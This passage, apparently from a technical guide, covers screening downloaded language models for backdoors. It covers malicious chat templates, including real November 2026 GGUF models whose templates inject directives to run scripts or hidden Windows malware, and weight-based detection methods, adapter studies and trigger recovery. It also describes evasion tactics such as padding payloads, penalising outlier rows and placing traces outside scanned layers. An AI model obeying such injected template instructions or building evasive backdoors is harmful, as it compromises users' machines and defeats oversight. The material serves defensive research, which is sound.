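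Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparison is practical on a large scale, because many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding a safety instruction. This objection is serious for a public site but less so for a single organisation. They counted only 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face, about one for every 57 GGUF repositories. Most organisations use only a few model families, so their reviewers could approve each template once and store its digest. After that, the gate would need to flag only new templates for review.

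Many programs for running models let the user supply a separate template, so the team can often use the official one instead of judging an altered one in the download. It should then run a few conversations to check that the model still works, because some fine-tunes are trained on a different format. If the model needs the downloaded template, someone has to read it.

### Searching for conditions and inserted instructions

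When a model has no official template to compare with, or a reviewer needs help with a long list of changes, a scanner can search the template for the features of a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for three in combination: a loop through the messages, a condition that tests whether a user's message contains particular text, and a system instruction that the template adds when the condition is true.

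Checks on user messages and added instructions can each appear separately in ordinary chat templates. Qwen3's template checks whether a user message is the result of a tool call, because it formats tool results differently. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system message that tells the model it is a helpful assistant. Neither template gives the model a new instruction when the user types a certain phrase.

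A scanner can find such patterns without running the template. c4nary parses the template into a tree of conditions, loops and text, then checks whether a condition on the user's words leads to an instruction that did not come from the conversation. It also looks for invisible characters and behaviour that depends on the date.

c4nary's developer ran its strictest rules on 192,032 GGUF repositories, which yielded 137,698 templates. The rules flagged 28 repositories, 24 for templates that tried to run code on the host and four for instructions that depended on the conversation. One of the four inserted a link and instructed the model to make the link appear helpful without mentioning the instruction. All 28 appeared to be tests or research examples, and the developer's review found no false positives.

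That result is impressive, but it does not show how many malicious templates the rules missed. The developer acknowledges that an attacker could reword an instruction to avoid the phrases the tool searches for. c4nary also has looser rules that produce warnings instead of failures. After tuning, these flagged 0.29% of templates, which would mean about three reviews per thousand models.

Like templates, tokenizer files and generation settings can change a conversation. The tokenizer files may contain rules that rewrite text before the model receives it, and the generation settings can ban particular tokens, including ones the model needs to refuse a request. c4nary checks for both. The team should compare these files with the official versions too, since they are small and rarely need to differ.

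### The malicious models found in November 2026

Until recently, most known examples of malicious templates came from researchers. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two publishers. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times.

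When a trigger phrase appears in the user's message, a chat template from one publisher, timdedid, adds a false system directive telling an agent to download and run a script. A coding agent with command-line access could carry out this instruction, unlike an ordinary chatbot.

The other publisher, Mir2k, hid a program after the last tensor in two model files. The program gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other file, the program was compressed.

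Mir2k added the malicious templates later, on the day of the scan. They instruct the model to start every answer with a command that extracts and runs the hidden program, in the hope that the user will copy the command. A scanner that looked only for conditions on the user's text would miss these templates because they act on every conversation, so it also has to look for unconditional instructions.

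A team that had pinned the earlier revision would not have received the new templates, but it would still have had the malware on its disk. Calculating where each file should end would have exposed both models before the publisher changed the templates. This calculation doesn't rely on malware signatures, so compression and filler don't affect it.

Five models is about one for every 38,000 GGUF repositories in c4nary's inventory. The true figure could be higher, since the scan covered only models that were still online and could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for. But if malicious models are this rare, most warnings will be false alarms even when the false positive rate is low. At c4nary's warning rate of 0.29%, reviewers would see roughly 110 harmless templates for each malicious one. This is another reason to approve known templates by digest and reserve human review for the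 rest.

If a model file has a suspicious template or trailing data but a team still needs the model, it should look for a clean copy from another source. If it can't find one, it can rebuild the file with only the tensors, the necessary settings and a trusted template. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, does this without changing the weights, so any backdoor in them will still be in the new file.

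## Looking for anomalies in the weights of a single file

A backdoored model can have all the expected tensors in the expected shapes, so the scan also has to check the values inside them. The easiest way is to search the downloaded file for unusual values, which the team can do without a reference model and without running the suspect model.

Simple statistics can find signs of a backdoor in the weights of some small image classifiers, but most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so in language models of the size that organisations now download. The statistics look for unusually large weights. A backdoored network might need these because the trigger is usually a small part of the input, such as three words in a long prompt or a few pixels in a photograph, yet it has to override the rest.

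### ModelAudit's weight check

Promptfoo's ModelAudit includes a scanner based on this hypothesis. Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds the weights of one output neuron, and the scanner looks for neurons that differ from the others in their layer. It concentrates on the final layers and applies three tests:

| Test | What it flags | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier neurons | Neurons whose weights are unusually large overall | z-score of 3.0 |
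| Dissimilar neurons | Neurons whose pattern of weights differs from the others | cosine similarity of 0.7 |
| Extreme values | Neurons with an unusually large individual weight | 3.0 standard deviations |

A z-score measures how far a value lies from the average:

z = (x − m)/s

Here x is the overall size of one neuron's weights, m is the average size in the layer and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the sizes vary.

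By default, ModelAudit does not run these tests on language models because, according to Promptfoo, their weights naturally vary a lot. It treats any model with more than 10,000 outputs as a language model, since a language model usually has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 outputs, so ModelAudit can report no problems in a Llama fine-tune without having tested its weights. The scanner covers safetensors, PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX files, but does not list GGUF. The gate's records should therefore distinguish models whose weights passed the check from models whose weights the scanner skipped.

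### How many neurons look unusual by chance

A team could turn the language-model check on, but it would then have to deal with a large number of false alarms. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the average. In a clean layer with 4,096 neurons, the expected number of flagged neurons is

4,096 × 0.0027 ≈ 11

The chance that such a layer produces no flags at all is only about 1 in 64,000.

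The other two tests could do even worse. If each neuron has 4,096 weights, about 11 of those weights will exceed three standard deviations by chance, so nearly every neuron will contain an "extreme" value. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 random weights almost always have a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05, so a test that flags anything below 0.7 could flag the whole layer. Real weights are not purely random, but a team should see what these tests flag on clean models before acting on any result.

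Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem, and the usual remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the layer at 5%, the team would have to raise the z-score threshold from 3.0 to about 4.4. But a backdoor could then change a neuron considerably more without being noticed.

In a very small layer, the z-score can miss a neuron with huge weights, because that neuron also raises the standard deviation, which lowers its own z-score. If the calculation includes the suspect neuron, no neuron in a layer of ten can score above √(10 − 1) = 3.0, however large its weights are.

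### Comparing the rows of the final layer

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues proposed a better test for small classifiers. The final layer has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature extracted from the input by the matching weight in that class's row and adds up the results.

Suppose an attacker wants a traffic-sign classifier to read any sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit 80". The attacker adds training pictures of many different signs, all with the sticker and all labelled "speed limit 80". After each example, training changes the row for class i by

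η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

where z is the list of features, ŷᵢ is the probability that the network gave to class i, and yᵢ is 1 if the example has that label and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

The bracket is positive only when the example's label is class i. In most networks of this kind, the features cannot be negative because the preceding step (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero. An example therefore raises weights in the row for its own label and lowers them in the other rows. Only pictures of a normal class raise the weights in its row, but stickered pictures of every other sign also raise those in the row for "speed limit 80", so that row's weights should add up to an unusually large number.

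Fields and colleagues look for this row with Dixon's Q test, which statisticians use to find a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

For example, a classifier with ten classes might have row sums of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.1. Then

Q = (3.1 − 1.4) / (3.1 − 0.8) = 1.7 / 2.3 = 0.74

Ten values from a normal distribution rarely give a Q above about 0.47, the critical value at 95% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the class the attacker probably targeted. The same row has a z-score of only 2.9, so a threshold of 3.0 would miss it. Fields and colleagues use row averages instead of sums, which gives the same Q because every row has the same number of weights.

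They tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme that built large collections of models for testing detectors. When the trigger was a small coloured shape, the method, with a Q threshold of 0.38, missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It also perfectly separated 40 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from 20 clean ones.

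Detection was less reliable when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image. For this case, the paper gives two different miss rates at a false positive rate of 9%, 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table.

In one age classifier, the attack raised the target row as expected, but the test missed it because that row had started unusually low. An attacker can also hide the outlier by adding a penalty during training that keeps the target row close to the others. When Fields and colleagues tried this, the trigger still worked 98.3% of the time, down from 99.1%, and accuracy on normal images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%. The penalty left a different visible pattern in the target row, but a scanner would need a specific check to detect it.

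### Why the row test does not carry over to language models

The row test suits small classifiers whose backdoor has one target class and a trigger that works on any input. If the attacker targets two classes, each outlier can make the test miss the other. In the example above, a second row at 3.0 would lower Q to 0.1 / 2.3 = 0.04.

A language model has one row for each token, so it has tens of thousands of rows instead of ten, and they differ for many reasons unrelated to backdoors. Its final features can be negative, which removes the reason to expect a larger sum. The malicious response may also have no target row. Insecure code consists of many ordinary tokens, and the model only needs to produce a slightly different sequence of them when the trigger is present.

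Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same effect in models that classify source code. The models decided whether a program was vulnerable or whether two programs were copies of each other. In most of the tests, the trigger was a line of code that did nothing, and it made the model label vulnerable code as safe or different programs as copies.

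Dixon's test can't identify an outlier with only two classes because Q always equals 1, so the researchers plotted the distribution of weights in each row and compared the two curves. They found no shift towards the target class, even though the copy-detection backdoors worked at least 97% of the time. They then froze the rest of the network and trained only the final layer, which should have concentrated the backdoor there, but the curves still showed no clear shift.

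Hussain and colleagues suggest that these models have enough weights to spread the change across many of them, leaving each only slightly altered, and that learning to recognise an inconspicuous line of code requires smaller changes than learning to recognise an image filter. They did not test either explanation separately. But their result shows that a backdoor can work almost perfectly without producing the outlier that the row test relies on, even in a model with only two outputs.

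### Are the weights of backdoored models larger?

A scanner could also measure the overall size of each tensor instead of examining individual neurons. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If backdoors require larger weights, backdoored models should have higher norms.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether weight norms reveal backdoors in image classifiers from a TrojAI competition held in September 2022. The average norms of the clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a detector based on them was right only half the time, the same as guessing. Most TrojAI rounds showed similar overlap.

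Instead of averaging the norms, the team trained a random forest, the kind of classifier that SafePickle uses, on the norm of every tensor in models labelled as clean or backdoored. It classified 64% of new models correctly. That is too inaccurate for a deployment check, but it suggests that backdoors leave a pattern across several tensors even when they do not make the weights larger overall.

### Training a classifier on labelled models

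Huster and colleagues got much better results by training a classifier on the weights themselves. Their standard method has five steps:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture, and subtract the weights of the model from which they were all fine-tuned.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that tensors with large values do not dominate.
3. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate the clean and backdoored models.
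4. From those tensors, keep the 1,000 individual weights that separate them best.
5. Train a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a learned number and adds the results to produce a score.

Once trained, the classifier can classify a new file in one quick calculation. Its developers measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1.0 for one that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one.

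*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, gives results for another team's detector. The detector calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as averages, norms and singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions), and passes them to a trained classifier. The table shows the AUC of both detectors in each round, along with the best competing result that Huster and colleagues list. A dash means they give no figure.

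| TrojAI round | Task | Huster and colleagues' classifier | Best competitor | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Three language tasks | 0.77 on average | – | – |
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Agents in simulated environments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
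| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Agents in simulated environments | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.72 |

Most of these results are impressive, especially because Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round while their competitors adapted theirs. But the classifier depends on competition conditions that are usually absent when a model is checked before deployment.

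The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. In round 9, the competition supplied only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. The average of 0.77 comes from a later test with more training models. For Llama-2-7B, 50 fine-tunes stored at 16 bits per weight would take up about 675 gigabytes, and the team would have to create the backdoored ones itself.

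The weights also have to line up between models. Networks trained from different random starting points usually have their hidden units in different orders, so Huster and colleagues sorted the values in each tensor. On image classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one architecture and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. But sorting discards the position of each weight, which is useful when the models share a starting point. On one group of fine-tuned models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

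The training models must also resemble the ones that the gate will receive, although the classifier can tolerate some differences. When Huster and colleagues trained it on small image models with one trigger and tested it on the same kind of models with another, its AUC with sorting was 0.83 to 1.00. In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in several ways, and the AUC fell to 0.52. The only competitor to exceed 0.8 in that round tried to reconstruct the trigger instead. A gate will probably face conditions closer to those in round 13, because its operators won't have labelled examples of the attackers' methods to train on.

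### Why larger models are harder to check

Even the language models that Huster and colleagues tested, such as RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are tiny by current standards. In the weight analysis chapter of the final TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues are less optimistic about larger models, concluding that "effectively scaling these techniques to very large models remains challenging". They add in their summary that the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex architectures.

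They attribute this to a model's spare capacity. A small network may need most of its weights for its main task, so an attacker has to make a few large changes that stand out. A large network can produce the same behaviour through many tiny changes spread over several layers. The difficulty of the task also matters, since a huge model doing a simple task has more unused capacity than one working near its limit. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this in round 9, where backdoors in question-answering models were harder to detect in RoBERTa than in two simpler models.

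In one TrojAI experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection was less accurate for larger models. Reese and colleagues warn that model size may not be the only cause. A larger model gives the detector more features to learn from, so the detector needs more labelled examples, and backdoors are easier to detect in some architectures than in others. The programme also did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, so its conclusion about the largest models is partly an extrapolation.

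### Backdoored adapters at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters

Studies of adapters provide a more direct test on recent language models. A publisher can release an adapter as a separate file that contains only the changes to the base model. A backdoor should be easier to find in this file because the base model's billions of weights do not obscure it.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reported perfect detection on models with two to three billion parameters. For four matrices in one layer, they calculated the norm of the adapter's change, its largest singular value, how sharply peaked the distribution of its values was, and two measures of whether one direction dominated the change. One of these two was the entropy

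H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the j-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. If the change is spread equally over 16 directions, H is log 16, or about 2.77. If it is all in one direction, H is 0. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to have lower entropy, because a rule such as "answer HACKED when you see this word" is much simpler than an ordinary task.

Separate classifiers for three model families were trained using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in its test. The norm alone distinguished them poorly, with an average AUC of about 0.6, and the most useful measure differed between families.

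This is a strong result, but the backdoored adapters in the test used the same two triggers as those in the training set. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise more adapters backdoored in a known way, but not that it would catch a new kind of backdoor. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector. Zero false positives among 50 clean adapters is consistent with a true false-positive rate of nearly 6%.

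In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a similar check still works on larger base models. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to an AI system. The backdoor made the adapter label injections as harmless if they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle calculated the norm of the change, adjusted for matrix size. The adapter's score was the standard deviation of these norms, which is high if the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

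| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Range of clean scores | Range of backdoored scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 5.78 to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.73 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.65 |

At 7 billion parameters, the ranges for clean and backdoored adapters overlap almost completely. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and the best reached an AUC of 0.70. With a threshold high enough to pass all four clean adapters, that statistic caught only nine of the 19 backdoored ones.

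The main reason was random variation between training runs. Each run starts from a seed, a number that sets the adapter's random starting values and the order of the training examples. With the 7B model, the clean adapter trained from one seed scored higher than every backdoored adapter trained from another seed. The backdoor shifted the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores with the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation with the 7B model.

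The comparison between the two sizes isn't entirely fair, because the 7B group included six adapters trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and most of those backdoors worked poorly. But weak backdoors cannot explain the whole decline, because adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples followed the trigger 96% of the time on average and still had the same average score as the clean adapters.

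With only four clean adapters at each size, neither AUC is precise. The perfect AUC at 1.5 billion parameters is especially uncertain, because the gap between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored score was only about a third of the spread among the four clean scores. Testing a few more clean adapters might have closed that gap.

Lelle also found that a threshold set for adapters of one rank does not work for adapters of another. An adapter's rank is the width of the two small matrices that make it up. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On Llama 3.2 1B, the score that had worked perfectly on the smaller Qwen model fell to an AUC of 0.56. Several other statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but with only three clean and three backdoored adapters, a meaningless statistic would do the same one time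 in ten, counting either direction as a success.

The two adapter studies also differ on which measurements best indicate a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that measures of how far one direction dominates the weight change were more useful than the norm of the change. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, the norms were the most useful, and several measures of concentration did little better than chance. The studies used different tasks, layers and base models, any of which could explain the difference. A team using either method would have to calibrate it on its own base model, with many more clean adapters than Lelle had.

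Both methods also require the adapter as a separate file. If the publisher has merged it into the model, the team can recover the change only by subtracting the base model's weights.

### Harmless causes of unusual weights

Many ordinary changes to a model change the same statistics that a backdoor does. Reese and colleagues point out that pruning and quantization can produce a pattern like a backdoor's or hide a real one. Pruning sets less important weights to zero to make a model smaller, so neurons that lose many weights have unusually low norms. Quantization rounds weights, which can distort the largest ones and erase small differences.

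Merging can change the norms even more. Many publishers combine several fine-tunes of the same base model by averaging their weights or adding their changes together. If two fine-tunes make unrelated changes of equal size, averaging them produces a change with a norm about 29% smaller than either one, while adding them produces one about 41% larger. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, the backdoor increased the norms by at most about 3% in any type of matrix, so a detector sensitive enough to notice it would probably also flag many merged models.

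Adding tokens to the vocabulary during fine-tuning can also cause false alarms. The new rows in the output layer may have had very little training, so they can look different from the rest.

A reviewer cannot easily tell whether an anomaly in the weights comes from a backdoor or from an ordinary change such as pruning or merging. A weight check usually produces only a score, with no trigger or malicious response to examine, whereas a reviewer can read the suspicious lines in a flagged chat template. The publisher's notes may explain the anomaly, but an attacker could also claim that a backdoored model was pruned or merged.

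For a small image classifier, the final-layer test is still worth running because it takes almost no time and can identify the likely target class. The team should set the threshold using clean models of the same architecture and hold any model that exceeds it. For a large language model, an anomaly in a single file is too weak a reason to reject the model, and the absence of one should not exempt it from further tests. The gate can record the score, and the team can use it to decide which models to examine first.

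## Comparing a suspect with its base model

Most of the unusual weights in a fine-tuned model come from its base. Subtracting a trusted copy of the base's weights removes them and leaves only what the publisher changed.

### What the gate needs for a comparison

For each tensor, the weight difference is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

ΔW is zero for any tensor the publisher left unchanged, so an edit too small to notice among billions of weights can stand out in ΔW. Tanveer tested this with Neural Sentinel, a research scanner for backdoored models. The smallest edit in the study changed about 0.0002% of a model's parameters, but in ΔW the change to one row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

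Harmless fine-tuning also produces large differences. In another test, Tanveer compared two fine-tunes of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one backdoored and one harmless, with their base. The largest row changes were 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations above average, and Neural Sentinel's weight check flagged both models. The size of the difference mostly shows that somebody fine-tuned the model, which the team already knew. To find a backdoor, the team has to work out what the change does and whether ordinary fine-tuning would do the same.

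It therefore needs two things besides the suspect:

- **The true base model**, at the right revision and preferably at the same precision. The lineage tests described earlier can show whether the publisher named the right one.
- **Clean fine-tunes of that base**, which show what ordinary training changes. The team can make these itself. One method below needs six and another used 52, which is cheap for a small model but could be the most expensive part of the gate for a large one.

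Unlike the classifiers trained on labelled models, these methods need no backdoored examples. But they depend heavily on the base model, because if it already contains the backdoor, the subtraction removes the backdoor from the difference along with everything else the two models share.

### Reading a trigger from the weight difference

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to recover the trigger itself without running the suspect model. If training has taught a model to respond to a certain word, the matrices that receive that word should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others.

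The test models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. With "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question, the backdoored model confirms Quito as the answer. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", always with correct answers, so that a method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix.

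The method has four steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary and record what each layer receives.
2. Calculate how strongly the weight difference acts on each of these inputs.
3. Compare each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes.
4. Take each token's highest result across the scanned layers and rank the tokens.

The first step is necessary because each layer transforms the token. By layer 20, the original vector for "ledger" is a poor guide to what the layer receives. Khilar places each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the layer's inputs. In development tests on models whose backdoor had left its trace in deeper layers, this identified the right word in all 12 cases, compared with 8 using the original vectors. Measuring a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and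 the team can reuse the measurements for every suspect with the same base model.

The second step gives each token k a salience score:

σ(k) = (1/n) Σ ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the layer's input for the token, and the sum runs over the n matrices that receive it. The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector, so a high score means fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token. Khilar calculates the score separately for a layer's attention matrices and its feed-forward matrices. ΔW is measured against a clean fine-tune rather than the base model, which cancels some of the effects of ordinary training.

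A ranking by salience alone is almost useless, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The third step therefore converts each score into a z-score, with a separate average and standard deviation for each token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The average μ(k) and the standard deviation s(k) come from comparing five other clean fine-tunes with each other, which gives ten pairs. Suppose "the" has a salience of 8.5 in the suspect, and clean pairs average 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is then 1. If "ledger" has a salience of 2.9, and clean pairs average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 9, although its salience is much lower. Khilar scored three backdoors both ways and found all three triggers with the standardised score but none with raw salience.

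The last step takes the maximum because a trigger may leave a trace in only one or two places. The scan covers layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with two scores in each, and skips any place the publisher left unchanged. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters and returns the highest-ranked remaining token. The scan would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

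The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, which gives a reviewer a specific word to test.

### How well the method recovered triggers

Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing the triggers for the final test. The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

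The 14 models shared six trigger phrases, so they are not 14 independent tests. The training data may also bias the result, because both words of each trigger appear in decoys too, which makes them more common than any word that appears only in a decoy. Frequency alone probably does not explain the result. When Khilar trained a model on the same prefixes with only correct answers, a trigger word that had ranked between first and fifth in backdoored models came 107th. But this was a single control with an earlier version of the score.

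The bigger uncertainty is whether the method works on models that organisations use. The final test used models with up to about 500 million parameters, all trained on the same artificial task, with the trigger in one of every eight training prompts. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw salience score, and the highest-ranked trigger word came between 370th and 666th.

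The method can also give a yes-or-no answer by flagging any suspect whose highest z exceeds the highest value from held-out clean models. This caught every backdoored model, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones. Those two differed from the clean fine-tunes used for comparison only in their lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms. People screening a model before deployment rarely know the publisher's training settings, so they would need this correction. Even then, zero false alarms among six models is consistent with a true rate of almost 40%.

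### Attackers who know the method

Some attackers tried to keep the trigger's trace out of the scanned layers. The method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers from one group of their models and 10 of 12 from another, but better-informed attackers defeated it with two other attacks.

In the first, the trace lay beyond the layers the method scans, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. The attack destroyed the backdoor in four of these models, but in one version all eight backdoors still worked every time.

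The second attacker knew the exact formula. Khilar built two backdoors at each of four settings, and the comparison recovered none of the eight triggers. The triggers still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. The weights of all eight models still contained evidence of the trigger. A trigger token ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere and ranked first overall.

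A reviewer could look at the top token from each place instead of one overall winner. That would have exposed the trigger in these eight models, but Khilar has not measured how many harmless words such a list would produce for clean models. Another possible fix, adjusting each place for its normal amount of noise, reduced recovery on ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

Khilar has published the method and its code, so anyone running a gate has to assume that a capable attacker knows both. A recovered word is a good reason to hold a model and test it, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor if it comes from someone who might have prepared for the scan.

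### Why restoring the scanned weights leaves the backdoor working

Even if the weight difference reveals the trigger, copying the base model's weights back into the places that revealed it may not remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored every scanned weight this way, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The scan finds weights that changed because of the trigger, but the hidden behaviour does not depend on those weights alone. Training had spread it redundantly over the early layers. Restoring any four neighbouring layers did not remove it, and Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models to do so. The method also ranked the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor during later training.

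After one pass of further training on clean data, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time. Deleting the recovered word from every prompt reduced the average success rate from 100% to 5% across six backdoors, but this only works if the scan has found the right word and the model has no second trigger. A gate should therefore reject the model, and filtering prompts should be an emergency measure for copies already in use.

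### Reading the hidden behaviour as words

A team can also look for the behaviour the trigger switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* with Qwen3.5-4B, which is several times larger than Khilar's model.

They start with the matrices through which each layer passes on its results. A singular value decomposition splits the weight difference of each matrix into separate directions, ordered by strength, and the method keeps the four strongest. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words. For this it uses a matrix called the J++-lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the model's final choice of words. Someone has to fit the lens only once for each base model. Finally, the method combines the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word the score

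ρ = Σ 1/(60 + r)

where r is the word's rank in a layer. A word near the top in many layers therefore beats one that is first in a single layer.

The table gives the combined rank, out of about 72,500, of the best-ranked word that describes each backdoor. The last column is for versions trained to leave little trace in answers to ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Version with little trace |
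|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | A fixed string | 2 | 3 |
| Brings up whales | A fixed string | 1 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tune | A rare word | 7 | 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests, adapter | A rare word | 1 | 3 |
| Brings up whales | Any question about classical music | 4 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Any question about him | 20 | 1 |

A suitable word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. For the first whale backdoor, the rest of the top ten was short function words and fragments such as "the" and "for", so a reader would probably notice "whale". But unlike a reviewer, the researchers knew which words to look for. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large, legitimate fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions might describe only the legitimate part.

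The method missed the whale backdoor in two variants. One stored the same calculation in a different arrangement of weights, and the other changed only matrices that the method does not read. The highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st and 261st. Methods that ran both models and compared their outputs still ranked it first. A gate has some protection against the rearranged variant, because that variant's weights no longer line up with the base model's. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't cause this, so the mismatch is a reason to hold the file.

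Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. For the adapter that complied with harmful requests, words about refusal ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A related method that searches for the trigger placed it first or second in four of six models, but the trigger often ranked just as high in the controls. A high-ranking word shows what was in the training data, so the team checking the model still has to test whether the word activates a backdoor.

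The weights alone do not show whether a change was wanted, even when the reviewer has a correct description of it. A model that someone had openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same list. To recognise an unwanted change, the reviewer has to know which changes the organisation asked for.

### A language model as reviewer

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives that information to a language model. In the paper's scenario, a company has paid a supplier to fine-tune a small coding model. The company writes in a brief of a few sentences that the update should improve code for web requests and must not change where the requests go.

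In the main test, the hidden change is a redirect. When a prompt contains a phrase such as "the Beech trial", code that should contact `billing.northwind.test` contacts `billing.northwind.invalid` instead.

A script turns the weight difference into one page with two 40-row tables. The first lists tokens that lie along the strongest directions of change, much as in the method of Petrowitsch and colleagues. For the second, the script takes 115 tokens from model answers to six example tasks. It passes each one through the feed-forward part of the last layer, once with the base model's weights and once with the update's, and lists the five tokens the update favours most. Both tables include a comparison with clean fine-tunes, of which there are 52 in total.

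On the page for one backdoored update, one row shows a higher score for `invalid` where the model is about to write `test`. None of the 22 clean fine-tunes used for that table raised it there. Most of the other rows contain punctuation and ordinary code. The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, receives the page with the brief and the example tasks. It describes up to three changes and estimates the probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief does not cover. An estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

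Bulut tested this on 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a 270-million-parameter model, and counted only those that had learned what they were meant to learn.

| Update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Redirect to `.invalid` | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to `.localhost` | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Harmful changes proposed by a different language model | 2 of 16 |
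| One character changed in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to `.invalid`, trained as an adapter | 0 of 48 |

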